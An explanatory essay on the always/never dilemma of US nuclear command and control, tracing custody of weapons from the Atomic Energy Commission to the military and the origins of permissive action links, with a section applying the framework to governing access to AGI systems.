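# The always/never dilemma of nuclear command and control as a model for controlling access to AGI

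## What is the always/never dilemma, and why apply it to AGI?

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, rules, devices and communication links through which a government manages its nuclear weapons and can order their use. It must meet two requirements. The weapons must work whenever the legitimate authority orders their use, even under attack (the Always requirement), and they must never go off by accident or without legitimate authorization (the Never requirement). Measures that serve one requirement often weaken the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this conflict the always/never dilemma, and every nuclear-armed state faces some version of it.

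Insiders in the United States speak of the "always/never rule". *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook on US nuclear weapons, states that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. The announcement of *Always/Never*, a documentary from the US weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, lists accident, equipment failure, human mistake and malicious intent as the causes that "never" has to rule out.

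Neither "always" nor "never" is quite literal. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive that sets US policy, defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without implying absolute assurance. According to the handbook, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per credible accident. Engineers can work toward figures like these when the threat is a fire or a dropped bomb. But most of the dilemma concerns people, and the risk posed by a disloyal officer is harder to quantify.

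### Why the two demands conflict

Suppose a weapon at a remote base has a coded lock, and the code is kept in the capital. An officer at the base who goes rogue cannot fire the weapon without the code, so the Never requirement holds. But if an enemy strike destroys the capital, or merely cuts the lines to it, a loyal officer at the base has no code either. He cannot fire the weapon, though he has every reason to think his government would want him to retaliate, because the lock opens only with the code.

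Giving a commander the launch code in advance lets him act when he is cut off, but it also lets him launch without authorization. Peter Feaver and Kenneth Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), examine this problem in pre-delegation, the authority that a leader gives subordinates in advance for emergencies in which they cannot reach the leader. A commander with such authority must hold everything that a valid launch order requires, or the arrangement fails in exactly the emergency it exists for. But he can then also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain, so the only remaining safeguard is trust in him.

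Specialists often describe the choice by what happens when a nuclear force loses contact with its leader. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, distinguishes forces that "fail safe", which stay unusable without central input, from forces that "fail deadly", which the people holding them can still fire. Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, explained why failing safe may not be the better choice. An enemy who believes that a cleverly designed first strike could leave the arsenal unusable has a powerful incentive to strike first, and early in a crisis. Feaver says that an arsenal disabled in this way "fails impotent". A state that pushes the Never requirement too far could therefore make nuclear war more likely.

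The always/never conflict can arise even without a lock, and *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes it in purely administrative terms. If leaders pre-delegate launch authority, fewer layers of authorization stand between a commander and a launch, so the response to an attack is faster but an unwanted launch is more likely. If leaders closely oversee every step, they reduce that risk, but the response is slower and they are more exposed to "decapitation", an attack that kills or isolates the leadership before it can give an order.

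In principle, a perfect control would resolve the dilemma. As Narang describes it, such a control would let the highest political authority enable the weapon at the moment of decision and never otherwise. If no enemy could cut communications with the capital, a loyal officer would have his code within seconds and the lock would barely reduce readiness. But real communications are vulnerable, and nobody can count on them at the height of a war. How severe the dilemma is therefore depends on how well communications survive, and a gain on one side need not bring an equal loss on the other. Feaver mentions sensors that keep a warhead inert until it has gone through the spin and change of altitude of a real flight, which protect against accidents and seem to reduce readiness very little. He also favors spending heavily on anything that gives a president more time to decide, provided the arsenal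 stays usable meanwhile.

### The third demand

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver developed his framework through a history of who held American nuclear weapons from 1945 onward. He describes three parties: the president, who has the legal authority to order nuclear use; certain senior officers authorized to detonate weapons without asking the president; and the lower-level officers who physically hold the weapons. Civilian control can break down at any of these levels.

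The framework also sorts systems into two types. Under "assertive" control, political leaders tightly centralize the power to fire, which favors the Never requirement. Under "delegative" control, commanders in the field can act on their own, which favors the Always requirement. Arceneaux and Narang both later found this distinction too static. Someone in the military has to fire the weapon, so every state hands over the ability at some point, and states differ in when they do it. Pakistan, on Narang's reading, keeps its weapons under close central control in peacetime, with components dispersed, and would probably hand over the ability to use them early in a crisis with India. China appears to wait until very late, accepting some risk that its forces will be unable to fire when it needs them. Much of this is inferred from strategy and public statements, because states closely guard the details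 of their command systems.

Feaver and Geers add a third demand that turns the dilemma into a trilemma: far stricter civilian control than governments require for conventional weapons. This demand is separate from the Never requirement. A country's law could make the chief of the general staff the legitimate authority over nuclear weapons, and its forces could launch reliably on his order and never without it. That country would meet both original requirements, yet no elected leader would have any say in whether it fought a nuclear war. The third demand rules this arrangement out, but some of the measures that keep civilians in charge worsen the conflict between the first two. For example, if only a civilian can release the launch code, an enemy has another way to prevent a launch, by cutting off access to the code.

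The United States formally meets the third demand by giving the decision to the president alone. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a weakness in this arrangement. When one person holds launch power, that person's main source of information and decision criteria gains enormous influence, and presidents make concessions to military expertise. Control that is entirely civilian on paper can therefore be much less civilian when the president decides.

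Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), concluded that political authorities had asked the military commands that ran the nuclear weapons "to do the impossible". The commands had to be ready at any hour to destroy an enormous variety of targets in the Soviet Union, whether the United States had struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic attack. They also had to avoid ever having a serious weapons accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Sagan thought they had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed the failures to the inherent limits of organizational safety, and explicitly not to incompetence.

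Feaver's testimony is only slightly less bleak. He says the dilemma has to be managed continually as changes in technology and adversaries shift the balance, and he warns against ever treating it as solved. He also describes a "paradox of control" that would explain why Sagan's organizations behaved as they did. The more tightly leaders restrict their subordinates, even to the point where the subordinates cannot do their jobs, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to find workarounds, which the leaders may never hear about. If Feaver is right, a rule that looks strict to leaders may be loosely followed in practice.

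### Four meanings of "control"

Arguments about who "controls" a nuclear weapon often go wrong because the word covers four different things. The first is custody, which means physical possession and the responsibility that comes with it. The Department of Defense's handbook defines it as responsibility for controlling access to a weapon and its transfer and movement. The second is technical ability, meaning whether the person holding the weapon can detonate it. The third is use authority, the legal right to order its use. The fourth is the decision whether using it is wise, which no device or statute can settle.

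*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares all nine nuclear-armed states, insists that authority "is not the same thing as ability". In most of these states, the people with authority to order a launch rank far above those able to carry it out. According to Narang, a British submarine crew has on board all the information it needs to launch, so it has custody of the weapons and the ability to fire them, while the prime minister has the authority. An American submarine crew also has custody, but according to the handbook it cannot launch until it receives an authorization code from outside. The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, but he has custody of none and cannot fire one without a chain of officers to carry out his order.

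Most of the famous safeguards limit the ability to use a weapon. A permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a weapon, withholds that ability from whoever has custody, and a two-person rule divides it by requiring at least two authorized people to take part in a critical action. Both make it more likely that weapons fire only on a proper order, but neither prevents a proper order that is a terrible idea from being carried out. Such an order does not breach the Never requirement as people usually state it, because the authorization is legitimate. This gap worries Lewis and Tertrais, who write that they have far greater doubts about leaving the choice to one unfettered individual than about whether retaliation would be certain in the most extreme scenarios.

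Feaver looks to people to fill the gap. He told the senators that engineers have been able for decades to build a launch system with no humans in it, and that every generation of strategic leaders has understood that this would be foolhardy. People bring risks into the chain of command, but they are also the only part of it that can notice when something is wrong.

### From warheads to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, treats the pursuit of AGI, above all by the United States and China, as a problem of international stability. The contributors consider whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. The Modern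 War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the more extreme possibility that a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human level, could disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its defenses. That is conjecture, but a government could become dependent on AGI without believing it. Once a system does much of a state's expert work in intelligence, logistics and network defense, losing it for a week would be a security crisis.

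Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes RAND researchers as saying that whoever steals the weights can exploit the model for their own use. The theft might also go unnoticed for a while because, unlike stealing a warhead, copying a file leaves the original in place. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours.

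Directing access is the practical ability to give an AI system instructions that it will carry out. It does not require possession of the model's weights. An analyst may have directing access to a model that runs in a distant data center, while the technicians who maintain the machines there may not be permitted to instruct it. Directing access also comes in degrees, since a system may follow an instruction from its developers that it would refuse from an ordinary user.

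A national AGI project is one that a government owns, directs or closely controls. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that such a project have a board with the power to approve or block the training of a large model at each new threshold of computing power, and the use of the project's internal models for specified kinds of research. Whether there should be a national project at all is disputed. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues against government control and treats calls for it as a familiar reaction to every major technological revolution.

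The nuclear precedent does not settle that dispute, because the Manhattan Project was a government program from the start, while private companies built today's leading AI models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* nevertheless predicts that governments will assert control over the strategic uses of AI. It also points out that once defense contractors build their systems on a company's model, the government has a direct interest in the reliability of that supply. The government then has an Always requirement even if it never has custody of the model.

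The four meanings of control apply fairly well to AGI. Custody is possession of the weights and the computers that run them. Technical ability is the access needed to direct the system. Use authority is the right, under law or contract, to instruct the system for a given purpose. Whether a given instruction is wise is a separate question, as it is with warheads.

The conflict between the requirements carries over too. Suppose a sensitive instruction to the system needs the consent of three officials. The rule stops a lone insider from using the system for his own ends, but it also stops an official from using it to help fight a network attack that has cut off the other two. One limit of the comparison is that a warhead ought to go unused, while an AGI would take instructions all day, too many for a president to approve each one.

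If a state comes to depend on an AGI, it has to decide who must always be able to direct it and who must never be able to. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy clearly must never be able to direct it, nor must an engineer who slips in his own instructions. The company that built the system is harder to classify, because the state may need its staff to keep the system running but may not want them to have a veto. The head of government is the hardest case, with the best legal claim to direct a national AGI in an emergency but also the best position to use it against political opponents. The Never requirement, as usually stated, does not protect against such misuse because it forbids only unauthorized use.

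## Who should hold the weapons, civilians or soldiers?

The United States first tried to meet the Never requirement by giving a civilian agency custody of all its atomic bombs at the beginning of 1947. From 1950, presidents gradually transferred custody to the military, which held every finished weapon by 1967. The main record of these changes is the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study from which censors have removed many of the numbers. The department favored military custody, but the study also sets out the arguments for civilian custody in some detail.

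### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Army had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first bombs. In the fall of 1945 Congress considered a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the board of a peacetime atomic agency and hold its top administrative posts. Congress rejected that idea and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five full-time civilian commissioners, and made it responsible for the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons. An executive order of December 31, 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's bombs and fissile material to the AEC.

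Supporters of the Act expected civilians to get more cooperation from scientists, many of whom had found Army rule arbitrary, and to make a better impression abroad. They also considered it a constitutional principle that civilians answerable to the president should control a force this powerful.

The military still had a place in the program. A Military Liaison Committee represented the services to the AEC, and the director of the AEC's weapons division had to be a military officer. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint organization of the services, trained soldiers to handle the bombs. Section 6 of the Act mattered more later, because it let the president direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it. He could therefore move the stockpile into military hands without asking Congress to change the law. Congress kept this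 power in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

At first there were very few weapons to transfer. When the AEC briefed President Truman on the stockpile on April 3, 1947, its written report left the number of weapons blank, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, told him in person that there were about 13. All of them were in parts, and the country had no competent team to assemble them. The news shocked Truman. The government could not have met the Always requirement then, whether civilians or soldiers held the bombs.

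### The two cases in 1948

The services had begun asking for custody almost at once. In November 1947 the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, Brigadier General Brereton, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready at all times. The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia the following February made the request more urgent, and in late May the two sides met in New Mexico to debate it.

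The committee defined custody for that meeting as a set of duties. The custodian would account for the weapons, guard them, inspect them, make what repairs he could, and release them for training and scientific study. The duties did not include deciding to use a weapon, so on paper the services were asking for a job much closer to a warehouse keeper's than a commander's.

The military's case rested mainly on unity of command. In a memorandum summarizing it, General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the Special Weapons Project, wrote that authority should run "straight and clean" from the president to the units that would fight. If two authorities control a single function, an essential step may be missed without anyone being negligent, because nobody is sure whose job it is. War planners also had to know exactly where the weapons were and what condition they were in, and the men who would use the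 bomb needed to have handled, assembled and repaired it beforehand. This last point was especially relevant in 1948, when bombs were delicate and a trained team had to assemble each one before use.

The AEC at first gave a technical answer. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said the bombs needed constant inspection and testing by highly skilled people, whose work on the stockpile also led to better designs. He did not believe soldiers could become qualified to do the inspection and testing.

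Donald Carpenter, a former arms-company executive who had replaced Brereton, proposed a compromise. He argued that the military could already do everything except the inspections that fed into new designs, so it should take custody and give the AEC's scientists access to the weapons for those inspections. Lilienthal refused, and by the end of June he had conceded only that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons deployed to bases overseas.

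Carpenter's proposal showed how weak the technical argument was, since soldiers could learn the skills they lacked or experts could visit them. Each year of training at the Special Weapons Project would make the objection less convincing. Lilienthal made another argument to the president, one that training could not address.

### The meeting of July 21, 1948

The Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin on June 24. Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. With the bombers and bombs separated, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal took the services' request to the White House.

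*The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) lists four arguments in the formal request for military custody of the bombs. First, divided control created an "unreasonable risk of mistake, confusion, and failure to act" in a surprise attack. Second, crews needed to handle the weapon constantly to gain confidence in it. Third, the military could disperse the bombs in advance, ready for prompt delivery once the president approved their use. Fourth, the military's experience in the field would improve later designs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and all three civilian service secretaries backed the request unanimously.

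The meeting lasted fifteen minutes, according to Lilienthal's notes in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948). He told Truman that the technical matters were not decisive and could be studied later. The real issue, he said, was broad policy, which the president had to weigh as chief magistrate as well as military commander. Lilienthal added that if Truman declared an emergency, the AEC could transfer the weapons effectively.

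The military's side then weakened its own case. Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, compared the bomb to a commercial product that a manufacturer improves after salesmen report customers' complaints. According to the diary entry that Wellerstein quotes, Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it is used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the Army secretary, complained that 98 percent of atomic spending went to weapons, which made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Truman had repeatedly told the AEC that he never wanted to order another atomic attack, so Royall's remark gave him a reason to keep the bombs in civilian custody.

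Lilienthal took part in the dispute, and his account makes his opponents look foolish. But a drier note of the same meeting, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), supports the substance of his account. It records his objection that the bomb was not simply another weapon and had the widest diplomatic implications, and Truman's statement that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep that responsibility.

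Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the request. In his public statement of July 24 (Truman Library, 1948), he called custody a proper function of "the civil authorities", on the principle that a free society places civil authority above military power. In his formal reply to Forrestal in August, he also gave practical reasons, including the close relation between custody and weapons research and the efficiency of the existing arrangements. Forrestal understood from him that the question might come up again after the fall elections.

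Truman's principle did not fully settle who should have custody, because weapons held by the Defense Department would also have been under civilian control, at least at the top. Congress had created the post of Secretary of Defense in 1947 and required its holder to come from civilian life, with no active duty as a regular officer in the previous ten years. AEC custody added a second chain of civilian control, independent of the department that would fight the war.

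The refusal also didn't settle who could order the bombs' use, although in practice the military couldn't use bombs it didn't hold. According to Wellerstein, the policy paper NSC-30 reserved that decision for the president, and Truman tacitly approved it that September. After that, civilian custody was no longer the main thing keeping the decision out of military hands, so a president could consider transferring custody to the military.

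### How the weapons changed hands

In response to Truman's decision, the two agencies planned and rehearsed an emergency handover. The service chiefs also ordered the Special Weapons Project to train enough people to take full custody whenever a president agreed.

The design of bombs at the time made a partial transfer possible. The fissile material sat in a removable capsule, and the rest of the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. On June 14, 1950, Truman gave the armed forces 90 sets of non-nuclear parts for training. The Korean War broke out later that month. Over the summer he let the services store non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, while the AEC kept the capsules in the United States. In an emergency, only the capsules would have to be flown out, which saved scarce airlift and allowed a much earlier first strike.

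The first capsules went to the Air Force the following spring. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked the president for a small number of nuclear components, and he called the White House. Truman had already made the decision when he met Dean on April 6, 1951. He named the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, as his personal representative for custody of the weapons, and the Air Force moved them to Guam in late June. Dean and his fellow commissioners had believed that, because they were responsible for nuclear material, they would be heard before any such transfer. Dean left the meeting with only the impression that Truman would consult the AEC and the State Department before using a weapon.

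The Joint Chiefs did not always press for more. Three weeks later the AEC and the Military Liaison Committee jointly offered to transfer enough capsules to match the non-nuclear parts already overseas. The Joint Chiefs turned the offer down as "untimely" without further explanation.

In September 1952 Truman approved a general formula, the "Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons". The Defense Department would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. The AEC would keep the rest. Since the military judged its own readiness, the formula set no firm limit on how many weapons the department could eventually request. But the president still had to approve each transfer, and a Defense Department plan to take over the entire stockpile at once did not advance beyond consultations with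 the State Department and the AEC.

President Eisenhower used the formula freely. In June 1953 he approved the deployment of nuclear capsules to match the non-nuclear parts at sea and at bases where the United States needed no other country's consent. In December 1954 he approved a plan to disperse weapons widely, both overseas and to operating bases at home. He wrote that he would direct the number of weapons to be transferred "in separate actions from time to time". His Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, told the Joint Chiefs that only transfers for later schedules would need further approval. The two statements do not quite agree, but the Department of Defense found no sign that anyone objected.

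Eisenhower made one large exception in August 1955, when he ruled that weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, would remain in AEC custody even at military bases and on ships. The AEC had to station its own custodians beside these weapons, and nobody could insert a capsule into one unless the custodian was present and approved.

The exception caused immediate trouble. If a crew loaded a high-yield bomb before the order to transfer custody arrived, it had to unload the bomb before the capsule could go in. If the crew had already taken off to escape an attack on its base, it carried an incomplete weapon and had to land before it could strike. Wilson wrote to the AEC in April 1956 that the double arrangement served no real purpose. He also pointed out that a civilian AEC employee aboard a warship could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying,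 however good his cover story.

A practice alert in June 1955 had exposed potentially serious delays in the emergency handover. Under a memorandum that took effect in May 1956, the head of continental air defense or any of several other senior commanders could declare a defense emergency. The AEC's custodians would then release all finished weapons without waiting for the president's specific approval. Each custodian held a code word and handed over the weapons if the commander's message contained it. The president's authorization also included advance authority to use nuclear weapons in air defense. The handover did not itself authorize any other use, but it took the weapons out of civilian custody before any order to use them.

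Officers soon replaced the civilians as well. Designated military officers, typically the ship's captain or the base commander, acted as the AEC's custodians on ships from mid-1956 and at every dispersed location from February 1957. In February 1959 Eisenhower ended the exception and directed the AEC to transfer all dispersed high-yield weapons to the Defense Department, which left the AEC with only a central reserve.

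The following table shows how quickly the stockpile grew during this period. The figures are Department of Defense totals at the end of each fiscal year.

| Year | Weapons | Who had custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | The AEC had all of them |
| 1951 | 438 | The AEC had nearly all; the military had non-nuclear parts overseas and a few capsules on Guam |
| 1956 | 3,620 | The military had dispersed weapons up to 600 kilotons; the AEC had larger ones and the reserve |
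| 1959 | 12,305 | The military had all dispersed weapons; the AEC had the reserve |
| 1967 | More than 31,000 | The military had all finished weapons |

The AEC gave up its last weapons without a dispute. By the mid-1960s its share had fallen to 1,800 weapons, about 6 percent of the stockpile, all at eight sites run by the Defense Department. In July 1966 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing them over, which would save 36 positions and $293,000 a year. President Johnson directed the transfer in February 1967, and the two agencies signed a new stockpile agreement in March.

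### Why civilian custody eroded

International crises explain much of the timing. The Berlin blockade prompted the request that Truman refused, and the Korean War led him to approve transfers. In August 1949, between these crises, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and Congress pressed for many more American ones. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the AEC's official history for these years, describes an "inexorable shift" in the agency's aims from hopes for peaceful atomic energy to the demands of national security. By 1952, according to the book, the AEC was no longer unique among government agencies in its independence and special status. It was therefore less able to resist transfers than it had been under Lilienthal.

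The weapons never went back to civilian custody when a crisis passed, mainly because war plans came to depend on having them close at hand. By 1955 American commanders planned to use a major portion of their atomic weapons within the first few days of a war, and they saw no practical way to bring up replacements in time. They also argued that a stockpile spread over many bases was harder for an enemy to destroy. Both arguments rest on the Always requirement. Each new base or ship made separate civilian custody more awkward, since a handful of AEC employees could look after a few storage sites in the United States but hardly hundreds of locations around the world. The services' demand for weapons was also still growing. In hearings before Congress in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put the Army's total requirement at 151,000.

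Divided custody depended on a removable capsule, which newer weapon designs eliminated. A civilian could keep the capsule in a locked room while the Air Force kept everything else, and neither could set off a nuclear explosion without the other. By the end of the 1950s the arsenal included "sealed-pit" weapons, with the fissile material built in, so whoever had custody of such a weapon had all of its nuclear parts. Missiles made divided custody even harder, because their warheads had to sit on top of them, ready for launch. The Department of Defense attributes the final transfer largely to this, because the time for operational decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes and AEC custody of warheads already mounted on missiles or loaded on alert bombers would have seriously weakened the deterrent.

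The AEC had also depended on the military for staff almost from the start. By 1950, about 1,500 trained servicemen were inspecting and maintaining the stockpile under AEC supervision. At a storage site code-named Baker, the AEC had eleven people and the military had about 500, including two bomb-assembly teams of 77 men each and roughly 200 guards. The other sites worked the same way. The AEC could not have done the work alone and had no plan to change that. Soldiers were already looking after the bombs, so Bradbury's argument that they lacked the skill no longer held.

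The two sides also disagreed about whether the bomb was basically different from other weapons, and official opinion moved toward the military's view that it was not. The Department of Defense's *Statement by the Acting Secretary of Defense*, which argues for transferring all completed weapons, says that atomic weapons "are not basically different from other weapons" because each is one element of a larger weapons system. Truman had told Symington the opposite in 1948. Under Eisenhower, who planned a nuclear response to all but the most minor aggression, it became harder to argue that the bomb was too exceptional for the armed forces to keep.

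### Had custody become an empty form?

At a meeting in March 1951, the AEC learned to its surprise that the military had for some time been inspecting the whole stockpile, including its nuclear components. Dean called AEC custody "an empty concept" and said that the real problem was to divide the work sensibly.

If custody means the physical power to keep soldiers away from the bombs, he was right. Eleven civilians could not have stopped a garrison of 500 that supplied its own guards. Later, the AEC's custodians at military bases relied largely on the Defense Department's communications, so an order from their own agency would usually have reached them over military lines. Civilian custody came closest to being a pure formality after 1956, when a ship's captain held the weapons for the AEC and, in an emergency, would also have accepted them on behalf of the Navy.

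The soldiers' own complaints, however, suggest that civilian custody did restrain them. According to the Nuclear Museum, when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, General Curtis LeMay's Strategic Air Command was ready to bomb the North but had no nuclear bombs. The military guarded the bombs but had no access to them, and LeMay was still bitter about it in retirement. The delays in the 1955 alert and the trouble with high-yield weapons also arose because officers waited for civilians to release the weapons, as the law and their orders required. Custody therefore gave strong protection against casual or premature use as long as officers obeyed the rules, but very little against a mutiny.

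Civilian custody also let a second agency ask questions. The Defense Department disliked this, and when it argued for a full transfer, it complained that coordinating with outsiders exposed sensitive information about war plans to people who had no need for it. But the questions could help the president. When the services asked in 1952 to store more non-nuclear parts overseas, Truman answered that the numbers he had already authorized seemed adequate, provided the services had not overstated their ability to transport and deliver the weapons. A president who controls each transfer can hold the services to such claims when they ask for the next one.

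The clearest test came in 1961. On January 16, four days before he left office, Eisenhower directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to transfer another large group of weapons to the Defense Department. On February 7, the AEC's acting chairman told President Kennedy that the agency would hold off so that he could review the order. The AEC was worried about sending more weapons to foreign countries and about eroding the civilian control that Congress had intended. The Joint Chiefs protested, and Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric wrote to Kennedy that he could not agree that a transfer to his department eroded civilian control at all. In *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House aide told the national security adviser that the AEC appeared to want to keep custody and had chosen a "rather poor way of saying it".

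Kennedy let the transfers resume on May 20, but he excluded additional weapons for allied forces and asked that a substantial reserve stay in the national storage sites. Seaborg released a first group and held back the rest until the White House explained what "substantial reserve" meant. The effect on deployments was modest because weapons production had fallen well behind schedule, though the Defense Department considered the effect on its war plans critical. Still, an agency that by then held only a minority of the stockpile had delayed a presidential directive for more than three months and brought the question before a new president.

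It could do so because Kennedy was willing to listen. Dean had the same legal position in 1951, when far more of the stockpile was in AEC hands, and he achieved nothing because Truman had already made up his mind. Section 6 of the Act ensured that the AEC could never have a veto over the president. Custody let the AEC slow down the military and inform the president, but not stop a president who wanted the weapons moved.

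Feaver divides this history into periods that do not fully match the transfers of custody. He dates the breach in assertive civilian control to 1950–1952 and the delegative phase to 1953–1958, as the transfers would suggest. But he has assertive control returning from 1959 to 1962, just after the AEC had given up the last of the dispersed weapons. The Department of Defense's own history describes the same turn, concluding that the department had won "its battle for custody" and "was soon to lose the war for control". Kennedy's advisers wanted to restrain the weapons wherever they were, including the ones on allied aircraft, which had alarmed Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1960. Taking the weapons back from the soldiers was no longer practical, so the restraint would have to be built into the weapons.

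## How can soldiers hold a weapon they cannot use without permission?

The United States responded to the loss of civilian custody with permissive action links (PALs), locks that soldiers cannot open without a code from someone else. Engineers built the first PALs for American weapons in Europe, where by 1960 some of the bombs hung under other countries' aircraft.

### Custody in Europe around 1960

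In December 1957 the governments of NATO, the military alliance between North America and Western Europe, agreed to stockpile American nuclear warheads for allied forces. The host countries would provide storage sites and guard them against enemy troops and saboteurs. The Americans would keep custody of the warheads and release them to allied pilots and missile crews if war came.

US law prohibited foreign governments from possessing American atomic weapons. The Department of Defense used the looser term "custody" instead. NATO's military headquarters defined the Americans as having custody of a weapon if it would take "an act of force" to obtain it, or information about it, without proper authorization. A bunker full of American guards met this definition. Because the definition didn't specify how much force, one American standing beside an allied jet arguably met it too.

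General Lauris Norstad, NATO's American commander, made the question urgent in January 1960 by putting allied strike forces on a "quick reaction alert" with complete nuclear weapons aboard. Each squadron he considered capable could keep two aircraft at fifteen minutes' readiness.

How much an American custodian could withhold depended on the weapon. With a slow system such as the Honest John rocket, he kept the nuclear capsule or an arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate, until a valid order arrived. Some Nike Hercules antiaircraft missiles had to stand ready on their launchers, so the Americans held the arming plugs and motor igniters and controlled the firing console. They could not remove a vital part from the longer-range Thor and Jupiter missiles without delaying a launch too much. Launching them required two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an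 officer from the host country, so American custody of these warheads, the department's historians wrote, "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the executive branch disagreed about whether these arrangements were legal. Representative Chet Holifield accepted that the United States still had custody of a bomb on an allied plane while the plane sat on the ground. But he said that custody ended at takeoff, and that the president had no constitutional authority to permit that before hostilities began. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought that loading the bomb already created joint custody, so Congress would have to change the law. He submitted a bill to do so. The State and Defense Departments replied that the United States kept custody throughout and that the president could let armed aircraft take off when an attack was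 imminent.

The Defense Department conceded that two keys meant joint control of a Thor or Jupiter missile, but insisted that the United States had full possession of the warhead because an American officer could stop a launch. This argument was strained, because the missile belonged to another country, whose soldiers guarded the site, and somebody could take the officer's key from him. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey, then on the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called the arrangement joint custody at most. He also complained that officials had assured Congress in 1958 that nuclear components would stay separate from aircraft and missiles, and that the committee had learned of the two-key system officially only by asking. The Defense Department kept the system classified even after newspapers had published photographs of it.

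Late in 1960 Holifield led a subcommittee to fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The members returned with "serious doubts" that the alert procedures complied with the law. They worried about accidents, poor communications and the stability of some host governments, and they wanted joint possession either debated openly in Congress or stopped. They also recommended a PAL on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

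The diplomats who had negotiated the agreements knew little more than Congress did. The Defense Department had never volunteered the details of its custody arrangements, according to a State Department memorandum of February 1961. The previous summer, a State official had set out to inspect some sites but got only as far as Paris because Norstad objected. According to the memorandum, the techniques had become so elaborate that nobody could judge an arrangement without seeing it.

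### From the interlock to Kennedy's order

It is uncertain who first thought of locking the weapons. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* credits the earliest known version to Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, in 1957 or 1958, but the weapons laboratories also investigated the idea and the Joint Committee claimed credit for it. The idea had reached the new administration by February 1961. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, Marvin Stern of the Defense Department proposed applying an "interlock" or "permissive link" to NATO's weapons. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, mentioned a communication delay of four hours. Censors have removed the surrounding text, so it is unclear which forces he meant, but a delay anywhere near that long would have been alarming if it affected aircraft kept at fifteen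 minutes' readiness.

Stern set out the proposal in a memorandum in March. A State Department lawyer analyzed it that July in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) and found three dangers. A local commander who distrusted his communications might fire without waiting for an order. An order to fire might arrive only after the enemy had destroyed the weapon, or allied troops might seize a weapon and use it.

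A mechanical interlock was available, or soon would be, and would help if allies seized a weapon. It would do little to stop an American commander from firing too early, presumably because he could have the means to open it. An electronic interlock with its own communications link could guard against both, and in principle would let the president himself control the final arming of each weapon. Stern thought such a device was some years away.

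Stern also hoped that the interlock would help satisfy the legal requirement of custody, but the lawyer doubted it. He wrote that custody meant physically keeping other people away from a weapon, while control meant preventing its unauthorized use. A lock provided control but not custody, although it would probably remove the main reason for seizing the weapon. This distinction explains why PALs could make the legal dispute much less important without resolving it.

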